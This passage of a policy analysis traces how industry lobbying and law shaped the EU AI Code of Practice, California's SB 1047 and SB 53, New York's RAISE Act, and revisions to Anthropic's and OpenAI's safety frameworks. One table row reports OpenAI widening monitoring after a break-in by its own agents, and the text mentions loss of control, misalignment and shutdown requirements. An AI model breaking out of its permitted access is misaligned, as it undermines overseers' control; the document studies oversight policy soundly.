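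The Act did not require the chairs to do this, however. Its preamble mentions harmful bias and discrimination when discussing systemic risks. Technical feasibility was not the problem either. In the second draft, the chairs said they had chosen the listed risks partly because developers could assess them or could reasonably develop ways to do so, and the list included discrimination.

The Members of the European Parliament who had steered the Act through objected that assessing several systemic risks had "suddenly become entirely voluntary" (De La Feld, 2025, *Key part of EU AI law under attack from hi-tech industry*). Reporters Without Borders left the talks, complaining of industry's "exorbitant weight".

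The final text, published in July, partly restored coverage of risks to fundamental rights. It has only four mandatory risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. But developers must also list other risks that could be systemic, and ALLAI's *GPAI COP Policy Analysis* (2025) notes that this exercise has to cover fundamental rights and societal well-being. A developer must therefore consider discrimination, though it can still conclude that the risk is not systemic and assess it no further.

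### Copyright checks

Developers often train models on collections of text and images that another company has assembled. Under the first draft, they would make "reasonable" copyright checks before signing a contract for such data. The second draft specified that a developer would seek assurances from the supplier and examine whether they were plausible. If the assurances were insufficient, the developer would look at random samples of the data. The chairs expressly ruled out checking every work, which would be unworkable for a collection of billions of items.

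Google and Microsoft objected that the copyright measures would "reverse the burden of proof". That overstates the effect of the checks on purchased data. Asking a supplier where its data came from does not change who must prove infringement in court, although the developer's records might help an author who sues, and that may have been the companies' real worry. Someone who followed the negotiations for a non-profit told Corporate Europe Observatory that industry's resistance to outside evaluation was "nothing compared to what we have seen on copyright".

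The third draft reduced the duty to check third-party data to "reasonable efforts to obtain adequate information", and the final text has no separate check, so a company that buys a dataset no longer promises to ask how the seller got it. Developers still promise to have a copyright policy, to respect websites' machine-readable refusals when they collect data themselves, and to install proportionate safeguards against infringing output.

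Judged by what an independent engineer would consider feasible, this is the clearest loss of the five. The checks in the second draft would have required some staff time but no new technology. The companies' objections were about legal exposure and the scope of the Act, which requires them to have a policy for complying with copyright law but does not mention checks on suppliers.

### Incidents and security

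The AI Act already requires developers to report serious incidents, so there was less to argue about. The first draft added near misses to the reporting commitment. Most respondents supported the commitment, but the chairs later only encouraged developers to report near misses, explaining that the first draft's wording had been inconsistent. This was a real loss, because aviation regulators learn a great deal from near misses when accidents are rare. However, the Act gave the chairs little legal basis for requiring such reports.

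The second draft also told developers to concentrate on incidents "that are more feasible to identify", such as deaths, damage to critical infrastructure and harm to property. Those examples leave out only one type of incident in the Act's definition, breaches of fundamental rights. Such breaches can be harder to identify than deaths, which are usually recorded, because a person whom an AI system unfairly rejects may never find out. Concentrating on the more visible incidents is sensible for a small team, but the company will then find few of the others.

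The final commitment is more demanding in one respect. Developers must send a first report within two days for a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten days for a death and fifteen days for most other serious harms.

The security requirements moved in the opposite direction, becoming stricter in the drafts and looser at the end. In the first draft, the chairs set no security level and asked which standard would suit. Respondents wanted something more concrete, so the chairs chose Security Level 3 on a five-level scale from RAND, an American research organisation. Defences at that level should stop well-resourced criminals and disloyal employees from stealing a model's weights, but not the most capable states. The third draft kept that level as a minimum, allowed an equivalent, and added that developers would work towards higher levels.

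The final text replaced the benchmark with a "security goal" that each developer sets for itself. The goal must cover insiders and non-state outside attackers, and an appendix lists the expected defences. In the European Commission's *Safety and Security Chapter* (2025), developers also acknowledge that appropriate measures will often mean "at least the state of the art". A company that follows these terms in good faith may end up close to RAND's Level 3. Without the benchmark, though, an inspector must dispute the company's own goal before holding the company to that level.

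The chairs also dropped the second draft's numerical targets from the third draft, saying that they had "sharpened the reporting Commitments" instead. One target was for developers to use at least three kinds of monitoring after release for 75% of the gravest risks. Some of the targets were crude, such as one for the share of customers who report useful evidence, which depends on the customers. Others would have made it easier to catch a company doing too little.

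Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, thought the feedback was correcting the drafts where they went too far and where they didn't go far enough. The drafts partly support his view. Comments led the chairs to add a security benchmark, define who counts as a qualified evaluator and make the copyright checks more specific. But by July the code had lost most of the precision added in the second draft, while keeping most of the concessions to developers.

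### What a signature is worth

Everyone involved knew that a voluntary code would have little effect if no companies signed it. Early in 2025 Meta called the second draft "regulatory overreach" in a lobbying paper, and its chief lobbyist said the company would not sign without significant changes. Google also cast doubt on whether it would take part. One campaigner told Corporate Europe Observatory that if the companies refused, the code would be "a joke, a massive waste of resources".

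How much leverage a developer gains by threatening not to sign depends on what the drafters want. Suppose the strictest codes that five developers would sign rate 9, 8, 7, 6 and 3 on a 10-point scale. If the drafters insist on all five signatures, the code cannot be stricter than 3. If they instead want the highest total strictness across signatories, and developers who refuse do nothing extra, they should choose 6, even though the most reluctant developer won't sign. A code at 6 gives a total of 24 from four signatories, compared with 15 from all five at 3 and 21 from three at 7.

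The developer whose real limit is 6 now has a reason to understate it. If it claims 5.5, the drafters can get 22 by giving in, which beats the 21 they would get without it. If it claims 5, giving in would get them only 20, so they do better to move up to 7 and lose its signature. The bluff therefore works only if it is small, provided the drafters know roughly where the other companies stand.

The effect of a refusal also depends on how strictly the Commission can enforce the Act itself. Suppose it can hold every company that refuses to sign the code to a strictness of 4. A code at 6 now gives a total of 28 (24 from four signatories and 4 from the other company), while a code at 7 gives 29 (21 from three signatories and 8 from the other two). The fourth developer's threat to refuse the stricter code therefore no longer gives the drafters a reason to weaken it. Developers would also accept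 a stricter code than before, since refusing would save them less.

The Act allowed the Commission to impose common rules if the code failed, but in 2025 that threat looked weak because the Commission's priorities had moved towards cutting red tape and catching up with competitors abroad. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2025) called this shift a challenging political situation for the code. In February 2025 the responsible commissioner, Henna Virkkunen, promised that the code would not create "any extra burden", which gave developers reason to think they had little to fear from holding out.

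The last round gave the largest companies a further advantage. The chairs finished the text in private, and an opinion article, Tech Policy Press' *How US Firms Are Weakening the EU AI Code of Practice*, reported that a few leading American firms had bilateral meetings and exclusive access to the latest version. A company with that access could say exactly which sentence would keep it from signing, while everyone else was commenting on a draft from March.

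### Who signed, and what enforcement can show

By August 2025 about two dozen companies had signed the whole code, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Amazon, IBM and the French developer Mistral. Google signed but complained that the Act and the code risked slowing AI in Europe. Meta refused, citing legal uncertainty and measures that it thought went far beyond the Act. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security and called the copyright provisions overreach. Leading Chinese developers, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, did not sign.

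The drafters therefore did not give Meta everything it wanted. They may still have conceded too much to the other developers, since nobody knows how strict a code OpenAI or Google would have accepted. xAI accepted the safety chapter, including its rules on outside evaluation, incident deadlines and security, but refused a copyright chapter that the chairs had already softened. The safety chapter was evidently acceptable to most Western developers, so it may have had room to be stricter.

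Signing had a practical advantage. The Commission said it would treat signatories who fell short at first as acting in good faith and support them before punishing them, according to William Fry's *EU Publishes Final Draft of the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice*. The AI Act's duties for these developers began in August 2025, but the Commission could not fine anyone for breaking them until 2 August 2026. It can now impose fines of up to 3% of a developer's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

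The Commission has had enforcement powers for only four months, which is too short a time to test the code. It opened its first formal case under another digital law, the Digital Services Act, against the social network X in December 2023, and fined the company two years later. At that pace, the first decision on whether a developer kept its safety commitments would come in 2028.

Outsiders will struggle to judge whether a company has set its security goal too low or made little effort to find an evaluator. The first draft required developers to publish their safety frameworks and the reports on each model, with redactions. By the third draft, they had to publish information only "where necessary" to assess or reduce systemic risks. The full reports go to the AI Office, so the public depends on its officials to notice these problems.

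### Industry, the Act and Washington

The narrowing of outside evaluation is the change that most clearly came from industry, because the chairs set out the developers' objections and then described how they had accommodated them. It was also the earliest change, made in the second draft in December 2024, a month before Donald Trump returned to the White House, so pressure from his administration cannot explain it. The Act's limits weakened the chairs' position but did not require the change, and the chairs kept a version of the duty even though the Act does not spell it out.

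On copyright and discrimination, the companies asked for a specific change and got it in the next draft. Industry's arguments probably explain most of both changes. They were hard to dismiss because they relied on the wording of the Act, but that wording had not changed since the first draft, when the same chairs thought that both measures fitted it. By March, the volume of objections and the politics around them had changed. The Act probably explains more of the change on near misses than industry's arguments do, because respondents broadly supported the reporting rules and the Act requires reports only of serious incidents.

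The effect of American pressure is harder to trace. Vice-President JD Vance attacked European regulation at a summit in Paris in February 2025, a month before the third draft. In April the US Mission to the EU wrote to the Commission to object to the code, reportedly calling it too burdensome and pressing for a pause in the AI Act. The letter came too late to affect the third draft, which made assessing the risk of discrimination optional and reduced the copyright checks. It could have affected the final text, which dropped the security benchmark and the remaining copyright checks. But that text also restored some attention to fundamental rights, which the US government had no reason to want.

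The two kinds of pressure also overlapped, since the administration was defending the companies that were lobbying. A developer that says it may not sign is more persuasive when its government is threatening tariffs over European digital rules. The removal of the security benchmark is the hardest change to attribute. The chairs had included the benchmark because respondents wanted something concrete. It stayed in after a full round of comment, then was removed in the one round that most participants could not see.

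## Public comments and AI bills: whose objections change the text

American agencies publish most of the comments they receive on a proposed rule, so anyone can compare what each side asked for with the final rule. Confidential submissions made that comparison impossible for the EU code. State legislatures' records are less complete, but they publish each version of a bill, and companies' letters about it often become public.

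### What comments change in federal rules

Jason Webb Yackee and Susan Webb Yackee (2006) examined more than 30 federal rules and almost 1,700 comments from 1994 to 2001. Business commenters influenced the content of the final rules, but other commenters did not. Businesses also had more influence when they supplied a larger share of the comments. *Administrative Conference & Empirical Research* (2015) describes other studies, sponsored by a federal agency that advises on procedure. Those studies found "a high degree of bias" towards regulated firms.

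Studies like these can show that rules changed the way businesses wanted, but it is harder to show that comments caused the changes. An agency may have changed its mind for other reasons, or heard the same arguments in meetings before it published the proposal. The 1990s sample also predates the government's website for online comments, which made commenting much easier.

Agencies discuss public comments when they publish final rules, but Alexander Love's *Hearing, Not Heeding* (2026) suggests that the length of that discussion is a poor guide to a comment's influence. Love analysed 854 federal rules from 2017 to 2023. About two-thirds of the agencies' citations to comments came with no change to the binding text, according to the summary in *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026). Agencies often cited comments they went on to reject, particularly those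 from well-resourced groups. Love argues that agencies answer important comments to protect their rules, because a court can strike down a rule if the agency ignored them. The study does not establish that the remaining third of citations reflect influence, since a change can accompany a comment without resulting from it.

Proposed rules also change a great deal no matter who comments. Leahey, in *Only One-Third of Proposed Regulatory Obligations Survive to the Final Rule*, reached that figure by counting individual instructions to regulated companies instead of whole documents. The true share may be higher, because this kind of matching can mistake a reworded instruction for a new one. Fan and Yao (2026) tried to correct this weakness in *Who Gets Heeded?*. They used a language model to match 70,075 comments on 36 EPA rulemakings to the obligations the comments addressed. The agency revised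 69% of the obligations that drew five or more commenters, compared with 51.5% of the rest. But within any one rulemaking the difference was too uncertain to establish, and most of the revised obligations had drawn no comments. Obligations that attracted opponents changed about as often as those that attracted supporters (62% and 68%), so the EPA does not seem to have simply counted objections.

Fan and Yao also found that organisations dominated the discussion more often for obligations that received only editorial changes than for those that changed in substance. This is weak evidence against the earlier finding about business, because the government's data hid the commenters' affiliations and Fan and Yao inferred them from the titles of comments. They counted any comment "on behalf of" someone as coming from an individual, although company lawyers use that phrase too.

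The kind of request also matters. *When Will They Listen?* reports that agencies made changes on 42% of the issues commenters raised about rules with large economic effects. Requests to clarify wording succeeded more than half the time, while substantive requests succeeded much less often. Mass campaigns had little success with the EPA. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *Are Agencies Responsive To Mass Comment Campaigns?* reports that 54% of the campaign comments it studied did not match the eventual changes in any of five respects, such as which companies the rule covered or when it took effect. A company that can present its objection as a drafting problem therefore has an advantage over a member of the public who signs a form letter, even if neither persuades the agency on policy.

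### What commenters cite when the subject is AI

In their own study, from November 2026, Tran and colleagues examined the evidence that commenters give to federal agencies considering AI policy. They selected 40 dockets, the public files on a proposal or a request for information, from ten agencies. Each docket concerned AI and had led to a government response, such as guidance or a report. The dockets contained 13,698 comments. The researchers removed 10,452 that were shorter than two pages, most of them from individuals, along with duplicates from mass campaigns and comments they could not read as text, which left 2,664. Businesses submitted 709 of these, more than any other group.

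The researchers then used a language model to extract the sentences that cited a source, along with the source itself. In a test on comments the researchers had annotated by hand, the model found between 81% and 90% of the citations, depending on their format, and about 80% of what it extracted was correct. The researchers sorted the sources into research articles, legal sources, government documents and websites. They used fixed rules where possible, and a second model with web search for many of the remaining cases. They checked 623 of the second model's answers, and 620 were right.

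The table shows how many sources each group cited for every one that a business cited in a comment of the same length.

| Commenter | All sources | Research articles | Government documents | Legal sources |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Universities | 2.4 | 8.2 | No clear difference | No clear difference |
| Civil society | 2.3 | 3.4 | 2.0 | 2.2 |
| Government bodies | 2.2 | 5.6 | 3.4 | No clear difference |
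| Trade associations and coalitions | 1.7 | No clear difference | 2.3 | 3.3 |

Businesses cited sources less than any other group except individuals. They relied mainly on websites, while the associations that often represent them cited far more law. Tran and colleagues suggest a division of labour in which firms speak informally and their associations make the legal case.

About half of business comments cited the business's own work, a share not reliably different from that of other groups, although the researchers had also expected businesses to cite themselves more. Thirty-eight organisations, including 13 civil society groups and 10 businesses, accounted for 55% of all self-citation. When businesses cited their own research, 64% of it had not yet passed peer review, compared with 38.5% for universities, but the business figure is based on only 117 citations.

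Tran and colleagues find little support for the idea that public comments *alone* cause information capture. If companies were overwhelming regulators with technical material, their comments should contain more of it than anyone else's, but they contain less.

The conclusion is reasonable, but the study measured the evidence commenters supplied, not what agencies did with it. Many of the dockets never produced a regulation, so there was no final rule to compare. Adjusting for length also removes some of what worried Wagner, since a firm can overload an agency with a lot of text that has few citations. The study also left out appended reports, but this probably matters less because only 165 submissions had more than one attachment.

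Citations are an especially poor measure of influence on questions of feasibility. If a developer says a safety test takes ninety days, the company has no publication to cite, and nobody outside it can supply a better figure. Tran and colleagues mention a survey of 115 former EPA regulators who said they valued comments with data and technical recommendations. A short letter with internal figures could influence a drafter more than a university's comment with forty references.

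### Influence outside the comment file

Most lobbying leaves no public comment for researchers to count. *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?* (Wei, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) draws on 17 interviews with people who knew American AI policy, including a congressional staffer, academics and think-tank researchers. None of the people approached for interviews worked for a company developing general-purpose AI at the time. The interviewer showed them a list of ways an industry can influence policy and asked which mattered most in AI.

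Agenda-setting came up in 15 of the 17 interviews. Companies set the agenda when they influence which risks officials think deserve attention, or offer their own safety policies as the natural model for a law. Advocacy, such as private meetings and dinners, came up in 13 interviews, and influence through academia, for instance by funding research, came up in 10. Managing information, mainly by withholding it, came up in nine. The status of technology executives and engineers came up in seven, as did the media. Overloading officials with information came up in only one, which fits Tran and colleagues' finding.

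These counts show how many interviews treated a channel as important, not how well it works. A list can also prompt answers people would not have given unaided. A former congressional staffer said that companies prefer to fight in the "technical weeds", and compared the experience to arguing with the military about its own statistics. The same person thought that giving legislators' offices more technical staff made the most extreme forms of regulation less likely. If so, technical advice can narrow the options even when it comes from inside the legislature. That might be because the extreme options are unworkable, or because industry had paid for some of the advisers, as Wei and colleagues report.

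Most interviewees did not think companies had already captured American AI policy. They worried more that industry would get weak rules or none than that it would use strict rules to shut out competitors. The interviews took place in January and February 2024, as California was taking up the bill that would test those worries.

### SB 1047 and Anthropic's letters

Early versions of SB 1047 would have let California act before an AI system hurt anyone. A new state body, the Frontier Model Division, would have reviewed developers' yearly certifications, according to an analysis by the California Senate Judiciary Committee. The attorney general could also have sued a developer for negligent safety practices.

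In July 2024 Anthropic offered to support the bill if legislators removed these powers. Its letter drew on the company's experience with its own safety framework. Senior staff had spent months refining the framework, yet its first use on a product launch "uncovered many ambiguities". Anthropic argued that the state might be wrong about what prevents a catastrophe, and that such a new field needed experimentation instead of prescriptive enforcement.

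Scott Wiener, the senator who wrote the bill, accepted much of this in August. Under the amended bill, the attorney general could sue only when critical harm was imminent or had occurred. An analysis published by Brookings, a think tank, says that Anthropic requested this change and that it "significantly decreases the protective power" of the bill. A smaller expert board replaced the Frontier Model Division. False statements to the authorities would bring only civil penalties instead of counting as perjury, according to THE Journal's *California AI Regulation Bill Moves to Assembly Vote with Key Amendments* (2024). TechRepublic's *Controversial California AI Law Moves Forward with Amendments from Anthropic* reports that developers would have to take "reasonable care" instead of giving "reasonable assurance" of safety. Wiener said the amendments had dealt with "core concerns from industry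 leaders".

Anthropic's experience is good evidence that a detailed rule written in 2024 would soon have needed revising. It is weaker evidence against suing negligent companies, because courts judge negligence by what a careful company would have done at the time, and that standard changes as methods improve. No independent party examined how often state officials would have been wrong.

The bill capped the penalty for a first violation at 10% of the cost of the computing power used to train the model, or $10 million if that cost was $100 million. If skipping a safety test has a one-in-1,000 chance of leading to a disaster, and the state can act only after a disaster, the expected penalty for skipping the test is $10,000. If the state can act beforehand, catches one in ten skipped tests and imposes the same fine, the expected penalty is $1 million. The gap is smaller in practice because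 the amended bill still allowed suits over imminent threats and victims could seek damages, though a company cannot pay more than it owns.

The audit and shutdown requirements survived the August amendments. The bill required "the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown", according to Digital Trends' *California governor vetoes expansive AI safety bill*. The final version applied this only to models that a developer directly controlled, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Gov. Gavin Newsom vetoes AI safety bill opposed by Silicon Valley* (2024). Developers can't shut down copies that others run from published weights, so this limit kept the requirement only where a company could meet it.

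Anthropic (2024) still had reservations in August, mainly about the auditing rules. Campus Technology's *Anthropic Announces Cautious Support for New California AI Regulation Legislation* (2024) explains that the bill would let a state agency set binding requirements for private auditors, and the company saw this as another form of enforcement before harm. But Fortune (2024) reported that Anthropic told Newsom the amended bill's benefits probably outweighed its possible harms. The benefits it saw included public safety plans and a requirement that courts consider those plans when deciding liability. Elon Musk, the head of xAI, also backed the bill. Developers would be unlikely to take these positions if they thought an audit or a shutdown switch was impossible.

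OpenAI opposed SB 1047 (Gluck, 2024, *California Gov. Gavin Newsom Vetoes High-Profile AI Bill*). The legislature passed it anyway, and Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. In the *SB 1047 Veto Message* (Governor of California, 2024), he argued that a law covering only the largest and most expensive models could give the public a false sense of security, because smaller, specialised models might be just as dangerous. He was objecting to which models the bill covered, and gave no reason to think that large developers could not comply. His objection had little effect on the replacement, SB 53, which he signed a year later, since it also applies only to models trained with enormous amounts of computing power.

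### The expert report and SB 53

The experts whom Newsom convened after the veto published their final report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), in June 2025. They say they received more than 60 submissions on their draft. Academia, industry and civil society each supplied at least a quarter, so industry supplied at most half. The report summarises the objections without naming who made them, so readers cannot tell whether the complaint that outside evaluation is immature came from developers or from academics who had tried it.

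Developers could have solved much of the access problem that commenters raised. Bommasani and colleagues note that companies' terms of service often prohibit safety research, so independent researchers risk losing their accounts or facing legal action. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection for this work. If officials treat lack of access as a reason to postpone audits, a company can make audits look less feasible by restricting access.

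The experts kept their recommendation for outside assessment. The changes they list in the final version include a discussion of free-speech limits on compelled disclosure and more emphasis on starting incident reporting with a narrow set of harms. They did not test whether enough auditors could be ready by a given date. But they had read the objections and no rule would have cost them money, so their judgement is the closest California had to an independent one.

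Legislators followed much of the report in SB 53. The law requires large developers to publish safety frameworks, protects whistleblowers and sets up a system for reporting serious incidents. But legislators left out the audit to satisfy opponents. The law also uses revenue to help determine which companies count as large, although Bommasani and colleagues had advised against general measures of company size because small firms, such as the Chinese developer DeepSeek, can build powerful models.

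SB 53 did not bring back the shutdown requirement either. The experts had focused on transparency, incident reports and which developers a law should cover, and the bill deals mainly with the same subjects.

SB 53 brought back enforcement before harm in a different form. California can fine a large developer up to $1 million per violation for failing to publish its framework, breaking it, misrepresenting it or not reporting an incident, even if nobody has been hurt. Anthropic had opposed enforcement before harm in 2024 but supported SB 53, which lets the developer write most of the standard. Its earlier objection therefore seems to have been more about who wrote the standard than about when the state could act.

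Leading developers already published frameworks, so they could support a law requiring them without changing much. The former congressional staffer in Wei and colleagues' study suggested that large companies may want to turn their existing practices into law, which places little burden on them and makes competitors match them. The public can still gain from such a law, because a company can no longer quietly abandon its framework.

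### New York's RAISE Act

The RAISE Act, which New York legislators passed in June 2025, would have barred large developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. In a survey of state proposals that month, Bommasani and colleagues also mention yearly outside audits.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December 2025 after legislators agreed to amend it. The amended law has no audit requirement and no ban on risky releases, and it cuts the maximum fines to $1 million and $3 million. Hochul said the changes were meant to create a common standard with California. The NYU Stern Center blames months of industry influence. Both explanations could be true, since companies had good reason to prefer California's terms.

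| Provision | SB 1047 as passed (vetoed) | SB 53 | New York bill, mid-2025 | RAISE Act as amended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Outside audit | Required | None | Yearly | None |
| Action before harm occurs | Only against imminent threats | Fines for breaking disclosure duties or the company's own framework | Ban on releases that pose unreasonable risk | Fines for breaking disclosure and reporting duties |
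| Ability to shut a model down | Required for models the developer controls | None | None | None |
| Deadline for reporting incidents | 72 hours | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in danger | 72 hours | 72 hours |
| Maximum fine, first violation | 10% of the cost of training computation | $1 million | $10 million | $1 million |

A common standard saves companies work, but it can also carry one state's concession into another state's law. When New York moved towards California's law, nobody had to show again that audits were unworkable, even though no independent party had tested that claim when it was first made.

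The fines did not need to be lowered to make them feasible, because any company covered by these laws could pay the original amounts. The ban on risky releases is harder to judge. Developers can reasonably object that nobody agrees on how to measure an "unreasonable" risk, although courts apply similar standards to other dangerous products.

New York kept some stricter terms. It created an oversight office in its Department of Financial Services, whereas California's legislators had abandoned their Frontier Model Division. It also kept the 72-hour deadline for reporting incidents, while California allows fifteen days. Many companies must meet both deadlines, so their experience in New York will show whether California needed to allow the extra time.

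### State laws and federal pre-emption

SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and the RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. A valid federal law can override either act where the two conflict, which is known as pre-emption. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. That December, President Trump signed an executive order telling the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court.

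An executive order cannot repeal a state law by itself. Hochul signed the RAISE Act just over a week after Trump's order, and Illinois adopted its audit requirement seven months later. But if a federal law pre-empted state audit rules before 2028, the Illinois requirement would end before any auditor had tried to meet it, and the claim that such audits are unworkable would again go untested.

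## How developers revise their own safety commitments

Developers wrote safety frameworks before any law required them, and they can still rewrite them. A company that finds one of its own commitments too demanding can change it without persuading a committee or answering public comments, so the company that proposed the measure also judges whether it is feasible.

### How a framework works

A safety framework sets out what a company must do when its models reach certain capabilities. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company chooses a danger to track, such as biological weapons, and sets a capability threshold. A model reaches the "High" threshold for biology if it could meaningfully help someone with basic training make a known biological threat. Staff test each new model for signs of this ability, for instance by checking whether it can solve problems in the relevant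 laboratory work. If the model has reached the threshold, OpenAI must protect its weights from theft and put safeguards against misuse in place before release. A group of senior staff judges whether the safeguards are good enough, but the company's leaders can reject its advice. At the higher "Critical" threshold, OpenAI must have safeguards ready while it is still developing the model.

Anthropic published the first frontier AI safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy, in September 2023. Google DeepMind followed with its Frontier Safety Framework in May 2024, and METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* counts twelve companies that have published one. The people who can amend a framework are usually also responsible for the company's business. At Anthropic, the chief executive and the officer in charge of the policy propose changes, and the board approves them after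 consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust, an outside body that helps choose the board.

A company can relax its safety framework at any step. Suppose its policy requires stronger security once a model scores 80 on a test, and a new model scores 85. The company could raise the threshold to 90, switch to a harder test, or accept weaker security. Any of these changes might be sensible, because the old test may have measured danger badly. Outsiders who cannot see the test results will struggle to tell whether the company is fixing a flawed policy or backing away from its commitment.

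### What changed, and the reasons companies gave

| Company and date | Earlier commitment | Revised commitment | Reason given |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | Full testing after three months of improvements to a model | After six months | Frequent tests left too little time for better ones |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | Persuasion is a tracked risk | Other company policies cover persuasion | It does not fit the definition of severe harm |
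| OpenAI, April 2025 | No exception for rivals' conduct | Safeguards may be weaker if a rival releases a similar model without them | The rival has already raised the risk |
| Anthropic, May 2025 | Security against insiders, except highly sophisticated ones compromised by a state | No sophisticated insiders covered | The threat does not warrant it |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | Pause if the next level of safeguards is not ready | Pause only in certain situations involving rivals | One company cannot do this alone |
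| Anthropic, April 2026 | Management chooses outside reviewers | The trust must approve the choice and can request a review | None |
| OpenAI, August 2026 | Monitoring focused on the riskiest work | Monitoring of all trial-and-error training and testing with tools, for its stronger models | A break-in by its own agents, and better hacking ability |

Some of these reasons concern risk, not feasibility. Anthropic removed sophisticated insiders from the threats its security standard covers because it thought that the biological danger came mainly from many users getting round a model's safeguards, and that few employees could steal a model anyway. That may be right, but the company made the change in the same month that it first had to meet the standard, so the change also spared it a difficult job.

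Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which lists past revisions, says the company made the October 2024 change because testing every three months had pushed staff to run frequent evaluations at the expense of more thorough ones.

Fortune (2025) reported that OpenAI, which had previously ruled out releasing any model above "medium risk," would now consider releasing "high risk" models with suitable precautions under its 2025 revision. That change is smaller than it sounds because the old rating already took safeguards into account. The revision's exception for rivals matters more. OpenAI may lower its safeguards in response to a rival only if it confirms what the rival has done, publicly acknowledges the change, judges that overall risk will not rise meaningfully, and stays more protective than the rival.

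OpenAI justifies the exception by arguing that its own safeguards would do less good if a rival were careless. This argument concerns the safeguards' benefits and would hold even if they cost nothing. Other companies reason similarly. GovAI's *Assessing Risk Relative to Competitors* found that six developers, including Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Amazon, indicate in their frameworks that they weigh a model's risk against that of competitors' models.

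OpenAI promises that if it decides a model needs a deeper examination, it will bring in independent evaluators "when available and feasible". It does not define "feasible", so a high price, a tight launch date or a shortage of evaluators could each excuse not bringing them in. In *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), OpenAI presented the revision as bringing "stronger requirements".

Google DeepMind revised its safety framework in February and September 2025. The February version recommended some precautions for the industry as a whole, on the grounds that they would do society little good unless every relevant company adopted them. The framework has since expanded to cover manipulation, misalignment (models acting against their developers' intentions) and models used only inside the company. A year after the February revision, Anthropic went further in making precautions depend on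 what other companies do.

### Anthropic's two columns

Anthropic's original policy was organised by AI Safety Levels (ASLs), each a set of safeguards for models of a given capability. The company said it would not train or release a model capable of catastrophic harm unless safeguards kept the risk acceptable. In May 2025 it put ASL-3 into effect, with tighter security for model weights and filters that block help with biological and chemical weapons. Anthropic (2026) later wrote that this level "did prove feasible", and at "reasonable costs to the operation of the company".

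The higher levels of Anthropic's safety policy called for stricter safeguards, including security that could stop states from stealing a model's weights. That is roughly Level 4 on RAND's five-level scale, one step above the benchmark that the EU's drafters adopted and then removed. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026, before it had to meet any such requirement. The new version has one list of safeguards that the company plans to adopt whatever its rivals do, and another of safeguards that it thinks the whole industry should adopt. Level 4 security is now on the industry list, and Anthropic says of the safeguards on that list that "we cannot commit to following them unilaterally".

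The company still promises to delay a highly capable model if it has a clear lead over every competitor. It also promises a delay if it has strong evidence that all competitors with such models have contained the catastrophic risks, and its own precautions fall short of theirs. In an April revision, the company added that it might also pause in other circumstances, but it did not promise to.

Anthropic's explanation combined several meanings of "feasible". The company warned that the higher safeguards "might prove outright impossible to implement without collective action". It cited RAND's view that Level 5 security is "currently not possible" as evidence of technical impossibility. But the standard it moved to the industry column was mostly Level 4, and RAND's remark does not show that Level 4 is impossible. For Level 4, Anthropic's argument is mainly about competition. It wrote that if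 it stopped to build defences while others carried on, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace". It also blamed an "anti-regulatory political climate", which concerns political feasibility.

Anthropic's old promise was weaker than many people thought because, as Williams and Freund point out in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, it always had an escape clause. In 2023 the clause covered only an extreme emergency, such as a reckless actor about to cause a global catastrophe. From October 2024 it covered any rival that was about to pass one of Anthropic's thresholds without equivalent safeguards. The 2026 revision therefore changed the starting point, which had been strict safeguards that Anthropic could relax if rivals were lax. Anthropic now starts with milder safeguards and will adopt stricter ones if its rivals do or if it is well ahead.

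Companies' starting point can decide the outcome even if their preferences don't change. Suppose three companies would each accept Level 4 security as long as the other two did. If all three start with it, none has a reason to drop it, but if all three start without it, none has a reason to adopt it first. Game theorists call this an assurance game. The starting point stops mattering if one company would stay lax whatever the others did, because the other two would then relax as well, and Anthropic fears a similar situation.

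The new starting point also requires more proof, because Anthropic must have strong evidence about *all* its relevant competitors before the second promise to delay applies. Anthropic admits it will often lack this information. If there were five competitors, each with an independent 80% chance of supplying convincing evidence, the chance that all five would do so would be about 33%.

#### Does the second column keep strict measures alive?

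Supporters of the revision can say that it keeps strict measures in public view. A legislator can compare the two columns and see what a leading developer considers necessary but will not promise to do alone. Anthropic must discuss the gaps between the columns in its regular risk reports. It also says that outside bodies with authority over all the leading developers would probably be best placed to carry out the recommendations. That amounts to an argument for regulation, and a developer that makes it will find it harder to tell legislators that the measures are pointless.

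The old policy also gave Anthropic a reason to avoid admitting that a model had crossed a threshold, because doing so could have forced the company to stop work. Williams and Freund think Anthropic had three options: pause and fall behind, keep the promise and invoke the escape clause, or drop the promise and explain why. They prefer the last. They first reacted negatively to the revision but came to see the new reports as a real gain in transparency.

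Critics answer that companies can ignore a recommendation without penalty. Williams and Freund partly agree. They argue that releasing a dangerous model in breach of a promise would have drawn intense scrutiny, whereas a company that reports a high risk and defends the release anyway will not provoke the same reaction. They also worry that other companies will copy the weaker promises without the added reporting. Mowshowitz, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, objects that Anthropic abandoned a commitment not to go ahead if that would be dangerous, and treats the revision as a question of trust.

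The law adds to the critics' case. California and Illinois hold developers to their own frameworks, but no developer can violate a recommendation addressed to the whole industry. Anthropic and OpenAI also publish separate documents covering their legal duties. OpenAI (2026) says its voluntary framework includes practices that go beyond what the law requires, so regulators may not be able to enforce even a firm promise in it.

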